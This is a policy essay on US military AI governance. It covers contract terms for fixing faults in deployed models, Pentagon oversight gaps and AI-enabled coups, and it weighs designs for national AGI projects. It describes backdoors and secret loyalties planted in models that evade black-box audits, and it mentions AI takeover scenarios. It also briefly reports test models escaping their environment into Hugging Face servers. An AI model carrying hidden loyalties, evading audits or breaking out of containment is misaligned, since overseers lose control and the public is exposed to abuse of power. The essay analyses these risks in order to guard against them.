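Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, thinks the new memorandum has more in common with Biden's than the White House admits, since both make commanders answerable for how their people use AI. He doubts that readers will trust this administration to carry out the new one. The privacy group EPIC is harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

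The ban on disabling is basically sound, since a soldier should not lose the use of a tool mid-mission because its maker objects to the war. It causes problems, though, when the maker wants to change the tool to fix a fault.

### A fault in a deployed model

Suppose the invented company's one defence customer runs the company's model on a classified network, where the model reads 4,000 intelligence reports a day and adds map coordinates to the places they mention. While testing its next model, the company discovers that the deployed one confuses places with similar names and gives the wrong coordinates in one report out of 2,000, or two a day. Analysts catch nine out of ten of these errors, so one gets through every five days on average.

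Neither the company nor the department can sensibly decide alone. The company knows how often the model makes mistakes, but only the department knows whether the coordinates will end up in a history of the campaign or on a list of targets. The department may not know that the fault exists unless the company tells it.

The department should control the switch that turns off the coordinates. If it turns them off and analysts look up each place by hand, at three minutes a report, the work takes 200 hours a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. Only the department can tell whether it has 25 people to spare, and whether units in the field would be worse off with a late location than with a slightly unreliable one. NSPM-11 supports this arrangement by requiring systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

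The company should write the patch and the department should approve it. The company should do the writing because nobody else understands the model well enough. A contract could set the timing as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fault, with evidence, to a duty officer who has a clearance | Company | 1 hour after engineers confirm it |
| Switch off the faulty function or decide in writing to keep it on | Department | 1 more hour |
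| Deliver a patch and a list of the answers it changes | Company | 24 more hours |
| Test the patch on the department's own tasks and accept or refuse it | Department | 24 more hours |
| Decide, if the patch is still waiting | A named senior civilian | 12 more hours |

If the department switches the function off after two hours, the chance that a wrong location gets through before then is about one in 60. If it leaves the function on for the two days until the patch arrives, the chance is about one in three. If approval took ten days with the function still on, two wrong locations would get through on average, and one might be a school or a hospital.

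Some faults need a response in less than two hours, such as a model sending classified text to the wrong network or continuing to work after an operator tells it to stop. The two sides can agree in advance on conditions that cut the model off automatically, and NSPM-11 does not require the government to give its approval case by case. The cut-off has to be outside the model so that the model cannot alter it.

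The contract should also define a "material" change, since a company that runs classifiers may adjust them every day. The company and the department could, for example, agree on 1,000 sample tasks. The department would have to approve any update that changes the result on five or more of them, while the company could install other updates and tell the department afterwards.

The company's other customers use the same model and should not have to wait for the Pentagon before they get the patch. But once they have it, outsiders may notice the change in the model's behaviour and work out what was wrong. A hostile intelligence service could then exploit the fault in the military copy. So the company should send the Pentagon the patch no later than anyone else and withhold the technical details until the military copy is safe, but for no more than a week.

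A department that distrusts updates may prefer to keep using the version it has tested. If a new model comes out every 60 days, the department would be six models behind after a year, and the engineers who knew the old one would have moved to other work. The price should include support for the old version for a fixed time, after which the department must upgrade or maintain the old version itself.

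If the department knows of the fault and refuses every remedy, the company's last resort should be to give notice and stop supplying new models. It should not be able to remotely switch off the model already running on a classified network.

### What a supplier cannot see

All of this assumes the company finds the fault. Many faults show up only in use, and on a classified network the company may never hear of them. During the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike.

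A company in that position cannot repair any harm its model may have contributed to, and cannot tell whether a customer has kept to its terms. OpenAI can see more of how its model is used through its cloud service, because its classifiers can examine requests as they arrive. But a request to compare two satellite images looks much the same whether the user is planning a strike or assessing flood damage.

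When an airliner crashes, American investigators normally bring in the manufacturer because it knows the aircraft, but they draw the conclusions themselves. An AI contract could similarly require the department to keep records of the model's prompts and responses and, after a serious accident, to tell a few of the developer's engineers with clearances whether the model played a part.

### The military's own safeguards

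If suppliers cannot see how the military uses their models, the military's own checks matter more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those checks in October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

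Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the proportions are weak evidence about the other 290. The staffing findings cover the whole department and are more worrying. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). The Pentagon agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by October 22.

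The Brennan Center for Justice has drawn attention to earlier cuts to two other checks, weapons testing and the prevention of civilian harm. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The department also moved to dismantle its programme for reducing civilian deaths, although Congress had written the programme's central office into law.

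In a January speech, Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That can be true of a tool that sorts supply requests. But judging whether it is true of a targeting tool requires measuring how imperfect the tool's alignment is, and the department has been losing the testers who would do this.

The Joint Staff also revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says this needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always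 in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the existing version lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The Pentagon had not published a new version by early December, so the latest public version was still the one from January 2023, announced in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The department may have finished a new version and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

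Meanwhile the Pentagon is building the organisation that will use such weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. A November 30 memo calls for the Pentagon to choose a commander by January 7, 2027 and for the command to start operating by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law in time.

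OpenAI's contract requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone uses its model in an autonomous system. The published terms do not specify who does the testing or whether OpenAI sees the results. A supplier that gives up control over a model in the field should ask for written terms that name a testing office outside the unit that wants the weapon and guarantee the supplier a copy of the findings, classified if necessary, before the first use.

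## Preventing a supervisor from using AI to seize power

Controlling who builds AI and what the models may do would help a president stay in office illegally, or help a general remove a president. Until now, doing either has required help from many people.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him by phone to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. The commander did not carry out the order, and other soldiers moved slowly. 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

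Civilian control rests on people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders as well as on law. Suppose an illegal order takes 200 people to carry out, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or warning an outsider. If they decide independently, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people are involved, the chance falls to 18 per cent. In practice, soldiers watch one another, so refusals tend to cluster, and a plot can survive a single refusal. Even so, a plotter who needs fewer people runs less risk of being stopped or exposed.

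*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, sets out this danger and describes three ways AI could make coups easier to stage. AXRP's podcast interview about the paper, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single person. Officials and soldiers have consciences, families and an oath to the constitution. A head of government could replace some of them with AI systems that simply follow the leader's instructions, and could defend this as ordinary obedience to the chain of command.

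Someone with access to a model's training could also make it loyal to them while it appears to serve everybody. If the armed forces then adopted the model, they would be installing the plotter's agents themselves. If the model helped to build its successors, it might pass this loyalty on to them. The plotter would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

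The last route is exclusive access. A small group with the strongest models, and enough computing power to run many copies, could plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone who might oppose it. The models would not have to be specially loyal to the group if nobody had trained them to refuse such work.

### Evidence and conjecture

History supports the first step of the argument. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half succeeded, though very few of the attempts took place in long-established democracies. AI can also do some of the helpers' work, as the NSA's plans for searching its data and the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine suggest.

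There is good evidence that someone can tamper with a model secretly. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Checking for such tampering is hard. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in a model. Auditors who could only question the model mostly missed it, while checks of the training data did better.

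A model with a backdoor falls far short of one that schemes for its master in situations nobody foresaw. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme this way, but might gain them soon. Models have improved since, so this reassurance may already be out of date. The idea that a loyalty would survive from one generation of models to the next is still conjecture.

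A coup without soldiers is speculative, because drones need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and no government has a machine force that could hold a capital city. Exclusive access to an advanced model is less speculative. The NSA and the first Glasswing partners had something like it with Mythos in spring 2026. Nobody has shown that an official used the model against domestic opponents, but a leader who wanted to use it to read a rival's messages would not have needed an automated army.

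### The case for a single national project

Some people who worry about AI falling into the wrong hands want the government to take charge of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

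In the chapter *The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two main reasons for a government AI project: a start-up cannot defend itself against an all-out Chinese espionage campaign, and the United States needs a "sane chain of command" in place of "random CEOs". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the country.

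In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the program its highest priority rating, which would oblige suppliers to fill the program's orders first. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a race to acquire AGI "threadbare". But the proposal matched political opinion in Washington, where Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating the industry.

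*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows what government supervision might look like under pressure. China steals a model from the leading American company, and the government tightens security and draws closer to the firm. Researchers then find signs that a newer model is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows development, the government pools the companies' computing power, and humans stay in control, but only a small committee holds that control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, discussed the same problem with Rodriguez, who warns in the introduction to their interview that a handful of superintelligent systems would control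 "the robot armies, the information people see". The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way, but it shows how a supervisor could prevent an AI takeover and still leave the public with no say.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have been less accurate than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a security clampdown, but Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls. As of late 2026, the laboratories are still separate competitors, though the 2028 deadline has not passed.

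*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the more basic objection that describing AI as a contest for national survival is itself dangerous, because leaders who accept the description stop considering a pause or cooperation with the other side. It draws on research into why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. Describing AI this way would also help a leader looking for emergency powers.

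### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024) concludes that merging Western AGI efforts would probably be harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. Forethought also published the coup paper, so the two works are not independent evidence.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies. The gain may be modest, since teams inside one project can race too, regulation could slow companies that stay separate, and rivals sometimes compete to look safer or expose each other's faults. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, but it might also prompt China to centralise its own work, try harder to steal the results, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

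Merging companies' AI projects into one could also raise or lower the risk of theft. With five companies, a thief has five security systems to try. If each company had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose them is 41 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own risk stayed below that. But it would attract much more determined attacks, and a successful thief would get the best model that all the country's chips and researchers could produce. Forethought also points out that some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with the size of a project rather than the number of projects.

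Concentrating AI development in a single project would probably make it easier to seize power. When there are several developers, a plotter's rivals have comparable models and people who can recognise a hidden loyalty in an AI. The developers also have a commercial reason to sell their best systems widely, since a company that stops selling immediately loses customers to competitors. A single project has no such reason, and its leaders would work closely with one president. Rules could require the project to share its models, but its leaders might ignore those rules once they had enough power.

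Supporters often answer that centralisation is inevitable, so it should be designed well. Forethought replies that rising costs point towards fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two projects can split the market and both profit. Governments can also buy from companies under contract, as the Pentagon now does.

### Rivals and allies

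A national project could frighten other countries into acting before it succeeded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that a rival expecting to lose the race could accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten escalation, from cyberattacks to military strikes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of war, losing control over AI, and locking in a bad regime as high under a US national project. It rates today's light regulation lower on war and lock-in but equally high on loss of control. These ratings are judgements, and the paper favours an international halt over both approaches.

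Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies. He ranks it against a private project and a national project on seven criteria, with 1 as the best rank.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair, and many share the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
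| Safe: it tests systems rigorously before using them | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: it does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those who run it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the ranks gives the private and national projects 16 each and the allied project 10. This treats every criterion as equally important, which few people would accept. In particular, the other six criteria matter only if a project is feasible. The two works also use "misuse" differently. Barnett and Scher rate a national project's misuse risk as low because terrorists would struggle to get the model, while Belfield ranks a national project worst on misuse because the government might use the model against its own citizens.

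Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and allies help pay for. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending. Allies would supply what the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. A surprise attack would be hard to prepare, because someone would have to persuade several governments to join.

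Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, which is the proposal's weak point. Allies would be consulted and could complain or leave, but an American president planning to seize power at home could ignore the complaints, and an ally that left would take its money but not the model weights. In the proposal's later stages, the partnership would also absorb the remaining private projects and perhaps become the only buyer of advanced chips, which would remove the competitors that Forethought relies on. The proposal offers more protection against war than against a coup. Forethought has since explored a project run jointly by governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, but the group does not plan to take the work further for now.

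### Executives, generals or civilian officials

Belfield's "national project" could have either soldiers or civilians in charge, and the difference affects how easily someone could abuse it.

| | Company executives | Military-led project | Civilian-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security from theft | Weakest; several targets and looser access | Strong vetting and guarded sites, but one very attractive target | Can borrow military guards and vetting; the same single target |
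| Racing | Companies race for customers and investors | No domestic rival, but secret estimates of the enemy can drive a race | No domestic rival; the law can order it to weigh safety |
| Abuse by insiders | A few staff could plant a loyalty, but they command no troops | One hierarchy holds both the model and the weapons | Separate hierarchies hold them, under the same president |
| Public accountability | Board, courts and general law | Elected president, but secret budgets and closed hearings | Elected president, with leaders who can testify in public |

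The wartime atomic project is the main test of military control. It had guards, censors and army security officers, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that the project hid its spending from the vice president and most of Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) adds in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several of the project's scientists later blamed its haste on mistaken estimates of Germany's progress. An AI project could make the same mistake if its staff learned about China's progress only through secret briefings.

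Civilian leadership matters most for preventing abuse by insiders. If a civilian agency holds the model, a general who wants to use it in a coup must win over a second organisation. A civilian-led project is therefore the better of the two national options, but it does little to protect the country from a president who wants to seize power, because the president commands both the agency and the army.

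Leaving companies in charge also concentrates power, and in some companies even shareholders would struggle to remove a chief executive. A founder could have a few engineers build a hidden loyalty into a model, and no inspector would have the right to look for it. A company that made a sudden advance might keep its best model for itself and use it to outgrow the state that regulates it. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that a handful of powerful companies already pose this risk.

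The reply is a good argument for supervising companies but a much weaker one for merging them. An executive has no police or soldiers, can go to prison, and needs governments to buy the product, while the head of a national project would already control the police and soldiers. Private development is most dangerous when one company is far ahead of the rest. Forethought suggests making such a company sell access to models nearly as good as its best. The company could also be required to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one. These sales would limit its lead without giving a president sole control of the best models.

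### Splitting the authority

Suppose one body approves the training of a model, a second guards the weights and a third decides on uses. A plotter would then need the cooperation of all three. But a president who can dismiss the heads of all three can replace anyone who objects, so dividing authority would only delay the plot. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal help, as does giving one of the three roles to someone the president does not appoint.

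Engineers could enforce part of this split in hardware. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key. If a congressional office held one key, an order from the president would not be enough to start the run. However, these chips need years of development, and because they would control only the training of new models, they would not stop a president from misusing one that was already running.

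### Looking for hidden loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne propose four layers of defence: protecting the computers used for training, checking the data, examining the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. They consider all four underdeveloped. Auditors should have the training records and the weights as well as a chance to talk to the model, because questioning models from the outside has worked poorly.

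These recommendations work much better against foreign spies than against a head of government, because the agencies that would carry them out all answer to the president. Intelligence agencies would help run the test attacks, NIST would write the standards, homeland security officials would share warnings, and defence research agencies would fund the science. To guard against a president, at least one auditor needs to work for somebody else, such as Congress or an allied government, and choose its own tests.

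An audit also covers only the version the auditors saw. A plotter could pass the audit and retrain the model the next day. To guard against this, the auditor can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who visits a data centre can recompute the fingerprint and compare the two. This takes little time and reveals nothing about the model, but the inspector needs access to the building and has to know which machines to check.

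### Records that nobody can quietly erase

A log of the instructions that officials give a model would help investigators find out who ordered what. The log needs protection from the people it might incriminate. Each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it. If the project sends the latest fingerprint to a court, a congressional office and an inspector every hour, an official could not rewrite last week's instructions without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints those offices hold. The offices would not need to see any secrets unless they had reason to ask.

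A log that officials can't delete makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it, and a leader who expects to win may not care what investigators find afterwards. The log is also useless if the leader runs an unrecorded copy of the model elsewhere. To find such copies, inspectors would need an inventory of the computers powerful enough to run the model, including classified ones. The log is most protective early on, when most officials are still unsure who will win and don't want their names in it.

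### The same models for courts and the legislature

If the executive branch has a much better model than everyone else, it can write orders, search records and prepare legal arguments faster than a court or a committee can check them. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing strong systems among several institutions. Courts and the legislature should get each new model at the same time as the executive and run it on computers that the executive does not control. Contracting directly with the developer would keep a hostile president from cutting off their access.

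Equal access would help a court recognise an illegal scheme in hours instead of weeks, but it would not enforce the court's ruling. In Seoul, lawmakers could see what was happening with very little analysis, but they still depended on soldiers hesitating.

### A safer design for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea and asks how to make one safer. The paper's seven features are:

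- reporting rules and protected channels for dissent;
- procedures for pausing the work;
- a board with binding authority;
- an internal auditor and a separate team that estimates risk;
- a division that follows rivals and plans for crises;
- research on how to verify international agreements;
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

Several of these measures would be valuable in any large AI project. Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run, and longer halts would need approval from steadily more senior people. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the power to refuse the next stage of training. The builders would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the next stage was safe before going ahead.

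The design mainly addresses accidents and loss of control. The paper leaves concentrated power outside its scope, which leaves gaps in the design. The board judges whether a model is technically safe, not how to use it, as far as the two can be separated. A president who wanted to use a well-tested, obedient model against political opponents would have little need to involve the board. Urgent warnings would go to the president over a network that the NSA might run. The paper does call for a plan against an "internal coup", with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. But the division that writes the plan could sit inside the Department of Defense, where a president or secretary who was plotting a coup would have access to it.

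The special inspector general proposed in the paper would also be vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

A few changes would adapt the design to this threat. Warnings about abuse of power should go to congressional leaders and the president at the same time. The board should approve any use of the model against people inside the country. Its members should serve fixed terms, and if a president dismisses one, the project should stop training new models until the Senate confirms a successor, so that the dismissal delays the project the president wants to use. These changes would not stop a leader whom the army was willing to follow in openly breaking the law, but they would force such a leader to act openly and early, while other people could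 still refuse.

### Refusing orders and obeying the chain of command

Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup. This is the only safeguard that works when someone gives the order, and it would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces people who might have refused. But it conflicts with commanders' need for reliable equipment, the concern behind NSPM-11's rule against suppliers disabling systems.

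Human soldiers face a version of this conflict. American troops must obey lawful orders and may normally assume that an order is lawful. But obeying an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was illegal, as a military court held after the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Under this rule, soldiers are expected to refuse plainly illegal orders and leave doubtful cases to the chain of command.

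A model that checked every instruction for legality would obstruct lawful work. Suppose the armed forces give it a million instructions a month, ten of them plainly illegal, and it refuses 90 per cent of the illegal ones and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would stop nine illegal orders and about 1,000 lawful ones. If it checked only the 2,000 instructions that involved force or surveillance inside the country, and all ten illegal orders were among them, it would still stop nine but would wrongly refuse only about two lawful orders.

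A short list of actions the AI must refuse is therefore much better than a general instruction to obey the law. The list could cover using force against a legislature or court, spying on judges and candidates, changing election records, and deleting the logs. Congress should write it, so that the AI's refusals are based on the government's own rules rather than a supplier's preferences. If the executive wrote it, the president's lawyers could declare exceptions.

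A model given an illegal order should refuse openly and do nothing else. A model that pretended to comply while sabotaging the order could not be trusted in a real emergency, and an enemy could exploit it by faking evidence that a lawful order was illegal. The refusal should go immediately to an officer outside the unit that gave the order, with a copy to an inspector.

A determined head of government would try to retrain the model, which takes little time for someone who has the weights. The law should require two independent bodies to approve any change to the listed refusals, and inspectors should check the fingerprints of the versions in use. The leader could still switch to another model without the refusals, so the rule must cover every system the armed forces and police use for these tasks.

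A model's refusal should not stop a lawful order from being carried out. Presidents may sometimes send troops to put down a real insurrection, and a model could misread the situation and refuse to help. The commander can then give the job to human soldiers, who can judge the situation and answer for what they do. The chain of command can still act, but for this small class of orders it again needs people willing to carry them out.

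## Keeping the supervisor answerable to courts, Congress and the public

Officials with power over AI might hold back a product for a poor reason, favour one company over another, or punish a critic. These abuses are much more likely than an attempted coup, which is itself unlikely. Courts, legislators and reporters can correct them only if they find out about them, so the limits on what a supervisor may keep secret matter a great deal.

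### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The US government can already stop private inventors from revealing their inventions in peacetime, even inventions it neither owns nor paid for. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens new applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the office issues a secrecy order. The inventor gets no patent and may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) explains. An inventor who breaks the order can face two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and ask for compensation.

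In fiscal 2017 the patent office imposed 132 new orders and lifted 28, which left 5,784 in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Thirty-nine of the new orders were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in. The video *Your patent sucks* reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders in fiscal 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) cites only about 50 new orders a year, out of 600,000 applications. That looks too low as an average, because the total in force grew by about 95 a year between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2025.

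Each order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and an expiry date does little to limit an order that officials renew by default. In 2017 the government lifted about one order in 200.

A secrecy order would seldom stop the release of an AI model, because it applies only to patent applications and a developer doesn't need a patent to sell access to the model's weights. But outsiders can at least count the secrecy orders each year, which they can't do for the government's requests to delay or restrict AI models.

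### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, and against a group of Seattle inventors who had developed a voice scrambler. Both protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a quieter arrangement. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the agency's chief lawyer. Davida joined them, as did Martin Hellman, who had criticized the short DES key.

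In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would reply quickly and explain any change it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. If an author objected, a five-member committee, mostly chosen by the president's science adviser, would make a recommendation, but the author could still ignore it and publish. Davida dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown that open research did any harm and that restraints would leave civilian systems less secure.

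Some American cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA for review and others refused. By most accounts the agency asked for few changes. The review system faded during the 1980s without a formal end, as the field grew and more research took place abroad. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to hold back a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the agency gave up.

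This was the closest precedent for the 2026 AI framework, since it was also voluntary and gave the same agency an early look. It probably did little damage to research, because everyone knew the rules and an author who refused lost nothing. A few AI companies with government contracts and export licences at stake can't refuse so easily, so the AI scheme is likely to last longer.

### The unpublished framework

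The White House has still not published its August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models, although most of it is unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a press report in which an unnamed official explained that the White House need not announce everything that is unclassified.

On August 7 the group asked four federal offices for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. None had produced a document by September 1, when the group sued. The defendants are the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The group did not sue the NSA, which decides which models the framework covers. It wants the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of the participants, the criteria for giving organisations early access, and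 the legal authority for all of it, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Congress had not seen the rules either, according to Protect Democracy. Yet it had to decide by September 30 whether to extend a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about security flaws. The new clearinghouse for flaws, which the White House calls GOLD EAGLE, depends on that protection.

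Freedom of information requests are a slow remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in fiscal 2025 and an average of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education. A developer that finishes a model every 60 days would complete almost three in that time. The law also exempts properly classified records. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued to obtain the NSA's studies of its own use of AI (ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024)). According to the ACLU of Florida, none of the documents it wanted had been released, "not even in redacted form".

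The government has some good reasons for secrecy. Thieves could use a list of the organisations that hold an unreleased hacking model to find it, and developers may share more if competitors can't read what they submit. Neither reason justifies keeping the procedure itself secret. The government could publish the deadlines, the eligibility criteria and the rules on what testers may do with a model without helping an attacker. Mingyan Liu, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does.

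Companies have disclosed more about a serious incident than the government has about its routine testing. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the models did. Protect Democracy argues that these researchers can't tell whether the government's tests cover the same kind of failure.

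### When secrecy has a strong reason

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement named no algorithms and described no methods. The companies had told the government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They also moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

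The case for withholding the methods is very strong. A company can repair a browser in days, but banks, phone makers and governments need years to replace an encryption algorithm. Until they finish, a published attack would help people read encrypted traffic they had recorded. The companies also told the public to move to the new standards, so people can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works.

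Keeping the names of the weak algorithms secret is harder to judge. Naming one would tell attackers where to look, and other laboratories have models that could search for the flaw. But a hospital that can afford to replace only half its systems this year needs to know which ones to replace. Secrecy also leaves people to guess what is broken. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Anyone who knew early which algorithms were weak could also have made money from it, so the companies and the government should keep a list of who knew and when.

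The companies and the government could disclose several other things without describing the attack:

- how many outside experts have checked the work, and who chose them;
- whether officials asked for any delay, and for how long;
- whether the NSA may use the attack against foreign networks in the meantime;
- a date on which someone will decide again whether to publish.

They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full write-up, which would let them prove later what they knew in December 2026 without revealing it now. The review date matters because people tend to keep secrets after the reason for secrecy has passed. IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis from 1974 until outsiders published it in 1990.

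### The first rulings on Anthropic

Courts can compel a government to explain its actions, and the fullest test of that power in AI is Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply chain risk. Secretary Hegseth signed two designations on March 3, each under a different law. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's sensitive systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing. Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in a California trial court.

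Within 17 days, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case goes on. It suspended the section 3252 designation, the president's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on free speech, fair procedure, and the law governing agency decisions, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*.

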